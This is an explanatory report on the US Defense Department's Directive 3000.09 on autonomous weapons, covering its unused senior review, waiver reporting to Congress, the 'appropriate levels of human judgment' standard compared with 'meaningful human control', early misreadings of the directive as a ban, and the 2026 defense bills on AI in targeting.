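The same outlet pointed out four years later that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that one had met them and received a waiver. The sentence allows both readings, since a weapon with a waiver is not "required" to undergo a review. But Smith was answering a question about waivers, and the article presented her reply as a denial. Her reply would have been badly misleading if she had known of a waiver, though she may not have known about every secret program. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for a ban on these weapons, doubted that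 foreign governments would believe the Pentagon. He recalled a remark by Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary: "we want our adversaries to wonder what's behind the black curtain".

In 2022 Allen wrote, without giving a source, that no organization in the department had "even tried" to get a weapon through the review. This is a stronger claim than Smith's, because an office might start preparing a submission and give up before anyone required a review.

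The Pentagon disclosed much less after that. On 30 January 2023, five days after the reissue took effect, officials told campaigners that they could not comment on specific weapons. They gave reporters the same response that summer and autumn without explaining why, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy came closest to an answer in August 2023, saying "We have started that process" but adding that it was "not unclassified".

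The expert's remark probably means that at least one weapon was under review or heading for one. It could mean only that the department was putting the new procedures into practice, but the Pentagon had published those procedures and would have had little reason to keep their use secret. The remark doesn't show that the officials approved anything. As of July 2026, Tan knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and of no official statement that it hadn't. He said that Project Whiplash, an effort to build armed autonomous jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

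### Why the review went unused

If Smith's statement was accurate, the review went unused for more than six years. The simplest explanation is that the exemptions covered nearly everything the armed services were buying. They already had Aegis, Phalanx and homing missiles, and their more ambitious projects had not reached formal development. Breaking Defense suggested in 2019 that the military also didn't want weapons that chose human targets. Its reporter had asked officers and officials about this for at least eight years, and all of them wanted AI to help people rather than replace them. People tend to give reporters acceptable answers, but this one was consistent with the publicly known programs.

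Allen thought instead that the procedure had put developers off. He called the lack of any attempt "perhaps the strongest proof" of the review's rigor. That is weak evidence, because the review would also have gone unused if nobody had wanted such a weapon. Better support comes from Horowitz, who wrote after leaving the Pentagon that fear of bureaucracy was holding back autonomous weapons. He was in a good position to know, although he was also arguing for faster development and named no particular weapon.

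Some of this fear came from misreading the directive. Allen cites an Army colonel responsible for requirements for anti-drone weapons. In 2021 the colonel believed that policy required him to keep a person in the decision to fire, but the directive exempted the kind of defensive weapon he was working on. Even a developer who read the text correctly might not have known how to start a review. It is hard to say how many weapons this stopped, because there is rarely a public record of ideas that engineers drop early.

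Some weapons may also have avoided a review they needed because their developers classified them as semi-autonomous. Until 2023 the purchasing process had "no box to check", in Scharre's phrase, so an office could misclassify a weapon without anyone noticing. This makes Smith's statement less reassuring, because the Pentagon would not have required a review of a weapon that nobody had identified as needing one. The dispute over the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile shows that this is a practical concern.

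These explanations overlap. If a company adds an operator's decision to a drone to avoid the review, the procedure has deterred an autonomous weapon, the design is exempt, and someone has chosen the classification. If the operator really does select the target, the company has built what the policy favored, since the directive gave semi-autonomous weapons an easier route. The change is evasion if the operator's part is only nominal, or if the weapon has an autonomous mode that its owners expect to use in a war.

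On the public evidence, the exemptions and a lack of demand are probably the main reasons weapons did not go through special review before 2019. Confusion about the directive likely also discouraged some proposals. There is no good evidence of deliberate misclassification or secret waivers, but outsiders would have had little chance of finding any.

### What Congress must be told

Congress has since required the secretary of defense to report waivers, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (Public Law 119-60), which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under Directive 3000.09 or a later directive that replaces it. The notice must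 give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver is likely to last.

The notice must be unclassified, but the secretary can put details in a classified annex. The committees do not have to publish the notice. They learn of a waiver only after it is issued, and a weapon could be in combat well within 30 days. The law does not require notice of waivers issued before it took effect.

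A different law covers ordinary reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the act for fiscal year 2025 requires a yearly report to the defense committees, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 added legal reviews to the report's required contents. Committee members may therefore already know whether any weapon has passed the senior review, though the public does not.

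The review process is still set by a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite. The Senate committee's draft defense bill of June 2026 would put the process into law, set more detailed testing rules and require a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version leaves more of this to the Pentagon. The Arms Control Association was unsure whether the Senate text would win final passage.

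## What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

The 2012 directive requires every weapon it covers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The standard is in paragraph 4.a and applies whether or not a weapon needs senior approval. The glossary defines "operating state" and "regression testing" but not "judgment" or "appropriate". Most of the standard's meaning therefore comes from the more detailed rules around it and from what American officials have said since.

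### The wording of paragraph 4.a

Under paragraph 4.a, a weapon's design must allow operators and commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls on the people who specify, build and test the weapon, often years before anyone fires it. Because the design only has to "allow" judgment, a weapon that gives its crew good information and enough time meets this requirement even if a careless crew uses neither.

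The directive calls for judgment by commanders as well as operators. An operator works the weapon, while a commander, who may be on another ship or continent, decides whether to send it, where, and with what restrictions. Because the directive includes commanders, a decision made hours before the weapon fires can count, whereas naming only operators would have suggested judgment at the moment of firing.

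The drafters wrote "judgment" where many people expected "control". Control is the ability to direct a machine or stop it, while judgment means weighing whether force is justified against a particular target at a particular place and time. An operator who approves a computer's recommendation every two seconds controls every shot but exercises almost no judgment. A submarine captain who studies a contact for an hour before firing a homing torpedo exercises a great deal of judgment, even if nobody can steer the torpedo afterward. The Congressional Research Service also reads the standard as requiring human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and not, "as is often reported", manual control of it.

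The phrase "over the use of force" is broad, because the use of force can be a single shot, a raid or an afternoon of air defense. The drafters could have written "over each attack" or "over target selection", a term the glossary defines. The sentence also sets no minimum level of judgment. "Levels" is plural and "appropriate" depends on the circumstances, so the right amount of judgment may differ from one weapon to another.

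### How American officials have explained it

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. American diplomats have had to explain the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" there several times. The *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015) described the directive's extra requirements as designed partly to "ensure" such levels, a slightly stronger verb than the directive's "allow".

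A year later, the delegation explained why it preferred "judgment". People shape what a weapon does from the start of its development until its use in the field, and not only when someone decides to attack a target. The U.S. delegation to the CCW's *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016) therefore called it "more useful" to talk about appropriate levels of human judgment. ("LAWS" stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

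At the same meeting, the United States argued that no "one size fits all" standard would work and that states needed "flexible policy standards", according to the *CCW Report*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. According to Tan, the United States said in a statement that year that the definition was deliberately vague because the right level of human judgment changes with the weapon's surroundings.

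The fullest explanation is in a working paper that the American government submitted to the CCW in August 2018, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*. The paper calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" and repeats that no fixed level of judgment applies in every context. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and land, sea and air, and even between functions of the same weapon. For example, a missile's computer might need no supervision to hold its altitude but a good deal to choose between two ships.

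The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a reference work for military lawyers that first appeared in 2015, says that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose duties on people, not weapons. A weapon's computer may determine a fact, such as whether an object is a radar, but the person using the weapon must make the legal determinations. The manual adds that this person's duty to take precautions for civilians may be greater if the weapon has more sophisticated autonomy. The precautions might include monitoring the weapon or building it to switch itself off after a set time.

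These explanations agree with one another and with Ashton Carter's later remark that a "man in the loop" rule would have been infeasible, but none gives engineers a test for whether a system meets the standard. They all came from the US government after 2012, so they are better evidence of how it has applied the phrase than of what the drafters meant.

### The rules that give it content

The directive's other provisions are more specific. Paragraph 4.a(3) sets requirements for the interface so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions in engaging targets". This comes closest to stating what operators need to exercise judgment, which is information and a way to act on it. The armed services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and must periodically review that training. Commanders in the field must use a weapon in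 ways consistent with its design, its testing and its operators' training.

An imaginary case shows how these rules can work together in a weapon that fires without a further human decision. A destroyer is escorting tankers through a strait, and its captain has been warned that the enemy has anti-ship missiles on one shore. A missile flying just above the waves at 290 meters a second would come over the horizon about 25 kilometers away and arrive in less than a minute and a half. The ship's last defense is a gun like Phalanx, which can hit the missile only in the final seven seconds before impact. Several missiles might come at once, and nobody could decide about each one in time, so the crew would need the gun's automatic mode.

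The captain decides to use automatic mode only on the 40 nautical miles of the route that the missiles can reach, which the ship covers in two hours at 20 knots. The crew blocks the gun from firing in the directions where the tankers and the ship's helicopter will be, and sets it to ignore anything slow or moving away. A sailor watches the display and can stop the gun. When the ship leaves the danger area, the crew turns automatic mode off.

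| Requirement in the directive | What it means for the gun |
|---|---|
| Trained operators can readily understand the interface | The sailor can tell at a glance that the gun is in automatic mode |
| The interface gives traceable feedback on system status | The display shows whether the gun is searching, tracking or firing |
| Operators have clear procedures for turning functions on and off | The sailor can leave automatic mode in a second or two, without a manual |
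| The weapon finishes an engagement in the time intended, or stops or seeks human input | The gun stops firing once the missile is gone and does not keep shooting at the debris |
| Operators and commanders understand the weapon's limits | The captain knows what else the gun might mistake for a missile |
| People who authorize, direct or operate the weapon use appropriate care (paragraph 4.b) | The captain does not leave automatic mode on when friendly aircraft are approaching |

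If the gun then destroys a missile, no human has decided to shoot at that missile. But the captain has exercised judgment over the use of force by concluding that an attack was likely, that hardly anything except a missile would approach fast and low over the water, and that the risk to everyone else was acceptable for two hours.

The directive's text supports this reading. Paragraph 4.c(2) allows human-supervised weapons to "select and engage targets" in defense of a crewed ship, and paragraph 4.a also applies to those weapons. If paragraph 4.a required a human decision about every target, it would forbid the design of weapons that paragraph 4.c(2) allows.

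The same gun could still fail the standard. If its display didn't clearly show which mode it was in, the crew couldn't make an informed decision, and the design would violate paragraph 4.a. If the display was clear but the captain left automatic mode on in a friendly port, with naval aircraft flying low overhead, the design would still comply, but the captain would probably have violated paragraph 4.b.

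The rule on time also keeps a weapon from acting on the captain's judgment after circumstances have changed. In 2018 the United States connected the rule with changes such as a negotiated cease-fire. A decision to fire that was sound at noon may be wrong by two o'clock, so a weapon that keeps attacking beyond the intended time is no longer carrying out its commander's judgment. The rule hardly matters for the ship's gun, because each engagement lasts seconds, but it may be the most important one for a weapon that searches for hours.

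### Meaningful human control

The main rival standard comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on the legal review of weapons. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, the group called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Later that year it set out three conditions. The people responsible for an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

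The phrase "meaningful human control" came into wider use. At the 2016 CCW meeting, members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups, wanted states to keep such control over target selection and "every individual attack" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016). The concern went beyond any one weapon, and Article 36's *Opening statement on autonomous weapons to CCW expert meeting, April 2016* (2016) described social unease about "the erosion of human control over violence".

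Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the idea in a briefing paper for the same meeting. They began with two cases that they thought most people would reject: a machine that applies force with no human control, and a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation. From these they concluded that control would need predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the context; timely human action, with a chance to intervene; and accountability.

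Much of what meaningful human control requires is also in the directive, which calls for realistic testing, an understandable interface, training and a way to turn functions off. A person who presses the button without thinking would also trouble the directive's drafters, because that person exercises hardly any judgment. The important difference is that meaningful human control applies to each attack, so a person has to know enough about that attack to be responsible for it. The American standard covers "the use of force" more generally and doesn't specify how many attacks one judgment can cover.

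The table compares how the two standards would treat four weapons. The results for meaningful human control are approximate because its supporters have never agreed on a definition.

| Weapon | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun in automatic mode for two hours | Allowed | Probably allowed, because a person limits the time, place and type of target |
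| A drone that searches a large area for nine hours and destroys any enemy radar it finds | Could be allowed, if senior officials are satisfied with the judgment made before launch | Not allowed, because nobody knows when, where or what it will attack |
| A jammer that selects enemy radars and cannot be switched off | Not allowed, because the directive covers non-kinetic force | Usually outside the standard, because jamming a radar is not normally an "attack" under the law of war |
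| A gun whose operator approves each shot in two seconds on a computer's advice | Doubtful, because the operator has little time to judge | Allowed if "control" just means a human trigger, but not by Roff and Moyes's test |

The radar-hunting drone is the most important case. An American official could argue that a commander who sends it over an empty stretch of desert, knowing that only the enemy operates radars there, has exercised sound judgment about the force it will use. A campaigner could reply that the desert may not be empty in the eighth hour of the flight, and that by then no one is exercising any judgment. The American standard permits the official's argument without guaranteeing that it will succeed, whereas meaningful human control, at least as campaigners use the term, rules it out.

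Campaigners object less to the ship's gun than the words "every individual attack" suggest. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that it did not expect a ban to cover automatic defenses like the Phalanx gun, because they follow a preprogrammed sequence in a structured environment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about weapons that search for targets.

Weapons that meaningful human control would allow and the American standard would not are harder to find. The jammer is a minor example, since it depends on the directive's wider scope, not on any difference between judgment and control. The two-second gun is a better example only if "control" requires very little, and Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to prevent that reading.

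Tan considers the two standards equally ambiguous. The adjectives are, since "meaningful" is no easier to measure than "appropriate". But the words "individual attack" give the rival standard a limit that the American phrase lacks, even if people can argue about where one attack ends and the next begins.

### The objection that "appropriate" has no measure

Human Rights Watch welcomed the reference to human judgment, which it considered essential for telling soldiers from civilians. But it found it unclear what level of judgment the directive required, and asked whether one operator supervising a dozen autonomous weapons could meet the standard.

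The directive doesn't say how many weapons one operator can supervise, and the answer depends partly on how often they find targets at the same time. Suppose an operator supervises twelve weapons, each of which gives a warning ten seconds before it fires. If each finds a target about once an hour, the operator gets a warning every five minutes on average and can usually look at each one properly. If all twelve find targets within the same minute, the operator has an average of five seconds for each, and some weapons may fire before anyone has looked at the screen. The answer also depends on what the weapons might hit by mistake, since a dozen guns firing at missiles in mid-ocean endanger far fewer civilians than a dozen armed vehicles in a town.

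The reply to the objection is that any fixed level would be wrong for some weapons. A rule of one operator per weapon and 30 seconds per target would make the ship's gun useless, because the missile would hit the ship before the gun could fire. The same 30 seconds would be too short for someone deciding whether to drop a large bomb near a hospital. According to Tan, the right level depends on several things, including the weapon's function, the time available, the environment and how the weapon might fail.

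This is a good argument against setting a single level, but not against setting any levels. Speed limits vary by road but are still set as numbers. The Pentagon could publish a minimum level of judgment for each broad class of weapon, such as a limit on how many weapons one person may supervise in a populated area or on how long a weapon may search without a new human decision. Neither version of the directive does this. In 2013, Human Rights Watch admitted that the level was hard to define, but said the department would have to define it if it pursued ever greater autonomy.

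Vague standards can work well when published decisions show how they apply. Courts have applied the duty of "reasonable care" for generations, and their rulings give drivers, doctors and manufacturers a fair idea of what it means. The directive's senior review could have clarified "appropriate" in the same way, but the Pentagon has published no decisions from it. Officials may have developed a shared sense of what is appropriate, but outsiders have nothing to compare a weapon with, so they can rarely show that it falls short. This makes the Pentagon hard to hold to account, although "appropriate" may be the right word for an engineer or a commander.

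### The defense bills of 2026

American officials place much of the human judgment before a weapon is launched, when people choose targets and plan attacks. AI is now used in that work too. Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran that began in February 2026, according to *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article by the Washington news outlet NOTUS. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, although many people worked in parallel and some of the planning may have started well before the war.

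The directive covers weapon systems, which don't normally include planning software. A commander could approve a computer's list of a hundred targets in ten minutes, an average of six seconds per target, and crews could then fire ordinary guided missiles at them. Each missile can still comply with paragraph 4.a. In their versions of the annual defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027, both houses of Congress drafted rules in 2026 that would cover earlier steps in this process.

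The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) has a section headed "Requirements for human oversight of use of force by the Department of Defense". The committee's text, as quoted by the Arms Control Association, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive requires only that the design allow people to exercise judgment, while this wording would require the department to make sure they do. For the ship's gun, a clear display would no longer be enough if the captain never thought about when to turn on automatic mode.

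Press accounts differ on what the bill mainly prohibits. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS says the ban covers the planning of attacks, which would extend the phrase well beyond weapons. NOTUS also reports that the bill does not specify what the judgment would look like.

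However, the bill adds a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility". According to the Arms Control Association, it also requires that people be able to supervise a system, intervene, and take manual control if it fails, and that the system record how it selected targets. Substantial parts of the text come from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). Kelly's bill defines ultimate human responsibility as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency", which includes understanding the context in which the weapon operates and being able to supervise or stop it.

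Kelly's bill is more concrete than the directive, but it has a similar loophole. It requires supervision, intervention and manual control "when appropriate given system design", and all its design requirements apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". A missile that nobody can recall might comply because recalling it would not be appropriate given its design. The bill's training rules are firmer, and the Patriot crews of 2003 would have benefited from them. Operators would take regular tests in identifying targets manually, so they could still do it when the automation was unavailable or unreliable.

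The House draft would extend the directive's scope but does not repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, as a subcommittee published it in May, would give the Pentagon a year to revise Directive 3000.09 and related policies to cover AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. These include systems for planning operations, developing targets, recommending attacks and "weaponeering", which means working out which weapon to use on a target and how many.

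In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". He said that planning normally involves many people with different expertise who check one another's work, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer. If he is right, a commander who approves a plan made by AI may be exercising less judgment than one who approves the same plan from a human staff.

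The House section does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it might do more to set a standard for it. It would require the Pentagon to sort systems by mission, autonomy, human involvement and the consequences of their use, and to set requirements for each category. Critics of the word "appropriate" have lacked roughly this kind of standard. But the section leaves the categories and the requirements to the Pentagon, and it calls for rules on operator intervention that are "realistic and combat-effective", wording that officials could use to justify quite weak rules.

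Neither draft appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House committee's bill went to the full House on 15 June, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The last action on the Senate committee's bill was the withdrawal of a motion to begin debate on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a service that tracks legislation. The two committees were evidently still at work in the autumn, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce addressed its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to their leaders on 6 October. Such a delay is normal, as the previous year's act became law on 18 December, and negotiators from the two houses often settle the final wording only a few weeks before an act becomes law.

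## Did the directive ban autonomous weapons?

The 2012 directive neither banned any class of weapon nor required a person to approve each attack. Journalists, campaigners and Army officers have believed it did one or both, and in June 2026 a Pentagon official repeated the claim about human approval. The belief in a ban is partly reasonable, because for years no weapon went through the senior approval that most lethal autonomous weapons needed. There is less support for the belief in a "human in the loop" rule, and that belief may have discouraged the military from building defenses that the directive allowed.

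### What the text forbids

Paragraph 4.c lists the uses that are exempt from senior approval. Under paragraph 4.d, weapons meant for any other use need approval from the three senior officials. A drone that hunts for tanks, or even soldiers, by itself comes under paragraph 4.d, so the officials can approve or refuse it.

Other parts of the directive are written as if officials might approve such weapons. Enclosure 3 lists what the officials must check before approving one. Enclosure 4 requires the armed services to submit "any" weapon outside the list, and lets commanders in the field use weapons in unlisted ways if they get specific approval. The Department of Defense would not have needed these provisions if it had meant to ban the weapons.

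In paragraph 4.c's rule on supervised defenses, the phrase "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" only limits what is exempt from senior approval, though it resembles a prohibition more than any other wording in the paragraph.

The directive does not ban any type of weapon, but it does forbid starting formal development of a weapon, or fielding it, without any approval it requires. A design that left commanders unable to exercise appropriate judgment would also violate paragraph 4.a, whether or not the weapon was autonomous. Three approving officials who disliked lethal autonomous weapons could have refused every one, and their successors could have approved several under the same policy.

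### Two separate mistakes

A ban on lethal autonomous weapons would differ from a rule that a human must always be in the loop. The table shows how each would have applied to four weapons, and how the directive applied to them.

| Weapon | Under a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Under a human-in-the-loop rule | Under the 2012 directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a ship that the crew has selected | Allowed | Allowed | Exempt from senior approval |
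| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while a sailor supervises | Forbidden, unless the ban made an exception for defenses | Forbidden | Exempt from senior approval |
| Jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Allowed, because it is not lethal | Forbidden, unless the rule covered only lethal force | Exempt from senior approval |
| Drone that searches for enemy tanks and destroys them | Forbidden | Forbidden | Needs senior approval |

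A strict human-in-the-loop rule would have excluded more weapons than a ban on autonomous weapons would. It would have outlawed the automatic modes of guns that the Navy had used for decades. Someone who thought the directive banned autonomous weapons would wrongly rule out the tank-hunting drone, which the Pentagon was not known to be close to fielding anyway. An officer who thought it required a human in the loop might also reject an automatic defense that the base needed and the policy allowed.

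### The first reports

In November 2012, Spencer Ackerman wrote in *Wired* that the Pentagon wanted to make sure no drone or other deadly robot "effectively automatizes the decision to harm a human being", according to *New US policy*, a page from Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a ban. This is a fair description of what worried the drafters, but it overstates the rules, because the three senior officials could approve a weapon that automated that decision.

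Other early readers understood the directive better. Wittes reprinted all of paragraph 4 on 27 November without calling it a ban. On the same day, Gubrud wrote that lethal autonomous weapons aimed at people were "not ruled out". Since the directive supplied separate guidelines for them, he thought that approval "would not be extraordinary". He wrongly counted three under secretaries among the approvers instead of two, but he understood how the policy worked within six days of its signing. He also predicted that the Pentagon would be able to use the directive to deflect questions about killer robots.

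Gubrud's post also shows how a careful reading of the directive could become less accurate when summarized or quoted. His summary of the policy, "Let the machines target other machines; Let men target men", describes the exemptions well but leaves out senior approval. The Stop Killer Robots page quotes his remark that the policy showed "some level of sensitivity" about robots targeting humans, but not his later point that the Pentagon could still approve such robots.

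### Human Rights Watch's moratorium

The most influential claim that the directive was a ban came from a Human Rights Watch press release, *US Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), published in April, a week before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London. It called the directive in effect "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons" and said that the policy "for now" required a human to be in the loop for decisions about lethal force. Both claims were mistaken.

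Human Rights Watch explained its reasoning in the longer review that went with the press release. Paragraph 4.c(3) says that autonomous weapons "may be used to apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force" against equipment. The group took this to be their only permitted use, and so concluded that the directive "prohibits the use of lethal force by fully autonomous systems".

People often read permissions this way, and they are usually right. If a sign says that visitors may park in spaces 1 to 20, most drivers will conclude that they can't park in space 21. But if the sign also says that visitors must ask at the office to use any other space, space 21 is not forbidden. Paragraph 4.d of the directive similarly requires approval for uses outside those the directive lists.

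Human Rights Watch had read paragraph 4.d, but called it a "waiver" of the prohibition. The directive uses that word only in section 2 of Enclosure 3, for the deputy secretary's power to set aside the requirement for senior approval in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch also called that power a waiver, and described it as a "loophole within this loophole".

Calling senior approval a "waiver" implies that the directive prohibits the weapon, because a waiver excuses someone from a rule. A requirement for approval only sets conditions for building it, and nothing else in the text prohibits it. The review also said the Pentagon had a "stated intention" not to pursue fully autonomous weapons in the near future, but the directive states no such intention.

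The word "moratorium" also depended on the directive's expiry date. Human Rights Watch wrote that the restrictions would last for up to ten years, which made them sound like a pause for reflection. Gubrud asked the Pentagon about the limit and reported in *US killer robot policy* (International Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2013) that a spokesman called it routine for directives and said the policy was "not a moratorium on anything". The directive supports this answer, since its expiry clause cites the Pentagon's general instruction on directives and doesn't mention any plan to reconsider autonomous weapons.

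Human Rights Watch was right that the restrictions could disappear, but they amounted to an approval procedure rather than a ban. If the directive had expired without a replacement, a lethal autonomous weapon would no longer have needed senior approval and would have been subject only to the ordinary purchasing, testing and legal rules.

Human Rights Watch qualified its claim more than many of those who repeated it. Its review said near the start that the directive was not the preemptive ban it wanted, and Steve Goose, the head of its arms division, said the policy "clearly leaves the door open" to lethal autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots page, for example, kept "in effect" before "moratorium" but said that a human must "always" be in the loop, where the press release had said "for now".

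Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that this misreading led some observers to think the Pentagon was stalling and contributed to the start of the campaign for a ban. The second claim seems doubtful, because Human Rights Watch had called for a ban two days before Carter signed the directive. Kahn also overcorrected by writing that the original policy "did not place any restrictions on development nor use", since it required three senior officials to approve a weapon twice.

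### When an unused procedure looks like a ban

The best argument for calling the directive a "moratorium" is that it could have worked like one. Gubrud himself acknowledged that the three officials could, in theory, block lethal autonomous weapons for as long as they withheld their signatures. As of March 2019, according to the Pentagon, no weapon had needed to go through the senior review. Until then, an outsider could not have told the directive from a moratorium by looking only at the weapons the United States fielded.

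Some people inside the Pentagon treated the review as much the same as a ban. Kahn writes that some of the department's leaders read it as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to developing autonomous systems. An engineer whose superiors think that way has little reason to propose one, even if the policy allows it. The belief can also sustain itself, because if nobody applies, nobody sees an application succeed, and the next engineer concludes that approval is impossible.

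The directive still differed from a moratorium in important ways. A government that has declared a moratorium has to end it, usually in public, before it can build the weapon. Under the directive, an armed service could submit a proposal at any time, and the officials could approve it in secret. Laboratories could build and test prototypes in the meantime.

Gubrud came to the opposite conclusion to Human Rights Watch. He argued that the policy meant "full speed ahead", because it overrode an older resistance within the military. Before 2012, he wrote, Pentagon spokesmen had routinely denied that the armed forces would even consider letting machines decide to kill. He also cited John Canning, a Navy scientist, who recalled senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objecting to autonomous weapons at a 2003 meeting. The lawyers assumed that robots could not comply with the law of war, and did not expect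 ever to be able to approve them. To get around this problem, Canning suggested letting robots normally attack equipment, including other robots, but not people.

Gubrud was right that the directive turned an informal taboo into a procedure that a weapon could pass. A taboo is often harder to overcome than a requirement for three signatures. But "full speed ahead" describes the directive no better than "moratorium" does. Although the directive made it possible to approve an autonomous weapon, it didn't make approval likely, and it didn't order anyone to build one or provide money for one.

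### Two officers in 2021

Colonel Marc Pelini gave the best-known misreading of the directive by a serving officer. In February 2021 he was in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint office for defense against small drones. He told reporters on a call that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop", and that under the department's policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. The department's news service reported this without correcting it, and DefenceTalk reposted the story as *US DoD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021).

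His first statement was nearly right, if "out of the loop" means that nobody is supervising. An unsupervised gun that shot down drones would have needed senior approval, and his office is not known to have requested that approval. His second statement was wrong, because paragraph 4.c(2) allowed a supervised gun to select and shoot down drones attacking a base without senior approval and without a person authorizing each shot.

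The news story's opening lines also gave a different explanation, that the "rules of engagement" required a human in the loop. These rules can be stricter than the directive. If they did require a human decision at the time, Pelini may have been right about what troops could do then. But a commander can change the rules far more quickly than a manufacturer can redesign a gun, so they are a poor reason to leave an automatic mode out of a new weapon.

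Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, spoke at a conference on the law of future war. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021), he asked whether a person could make 100 separate decisions when a swarm of 100 drones attacked, and whether a human was even necessary when the targets were unmanned. He added that "in many ways we do this already". The Army was defending bases against rockets with a gun derived from the Navy's Phalanx, so part of the Army already had the kind of weapon Pelini thought policy ruled out.

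Murray said that a person had to take part in the decision whenever a weapon would have "a lethal effect" on someone. He called this "well within our current policies". Strictly, he was claiming that his position complied with policy, not that policy required it. The reporter went further, calling it "official Defense Department policy". Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* later cited Murray as an example of military leaders who insisted that lethal autonomous weapons were strictly prohibited, which is more than he had said.

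Murray's line is also stricter than the directive. As he noted, Patriot missiles have an automatic mode. The directive exempts such defenses when they protect a manned base, even though they can shoot down a crewed aircraft without a human deciding to fire.

It is unclear where the two officers got their ideas. Neither mentioned *Wired* or Human Rights Watch, and the older attitude that Gubrud described may have influenced them more than anything published in 2012 or 2013. Murray's distinction between drones and people is close to the one Canning had proposed years earlier, and an officer could have learned it from colleagues without reading the directive.

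### The cost to drone defense

A hypothetical attack shows what was at stake for Pelini's office. Suppose a base's radar detects 100 small drones three kilometers away, approaching at 30 meters a second. They will arrive in 100 seconds. If an operator takes four seconds to check each target and approve a shot, the base can engage only 25 of them, however fast its guns are. In a supervised automatic mode, the guns could keep firing at anything that met the criteria for a hostile drone, while the operator watched for friendly helicopters and stopped the guns if one appeared. The 2012 directive put that mode on the easier of its two routes to approval.

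Gregory Allen of CSIS found it "remarkable" that, nearly ten years after the directive came out, an officer responsible for writing requirements thought policy forbade designs that the directive expressly exempted. Requirements tell manufacturers what the military wants to buy. An office that believes a person must approve every shot may ask for a good display and a fast "approve" button, and never ask for an automatic mode.

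Allen did not name a design that the office had rejected for this reason, and there seems to be no public record of one. Kahn made the broader claim that the directive's lack of clarity had "cast a shadow" over new military technology, but she named no weapon either. Pelini also told reporters that future defenses might "operate within a set of parameters", which suggests that his office was at least thinking about automatic modes. The evidence therefore shows only that the mistake could have done damage.

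### Corrections in 2022 and 2023

Allen published the bluntest correction in 2022. He wrote of Pelini, "He is simply wrong," and replied "It is not" to the report that Murray's line was official policy. He explained that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and recommended that the Pentagon publish a diagram showing which weapons needed the review.

The 2023 reissue included a full-page flowchart of the decisions that officials have to make, according to Breaking Defense. Michael Horowitz, whose office had written the new version, told reporters that the original had left some things unstated, which might have caused confusion. He wanted it to be clear that the directive gave a list of exemptions from senior review, "rather than a list of what you can or can't do", Defense One reported. Human Rights Watch had missed this point in paragraph 4.c(3). Horowitz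 also said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*.

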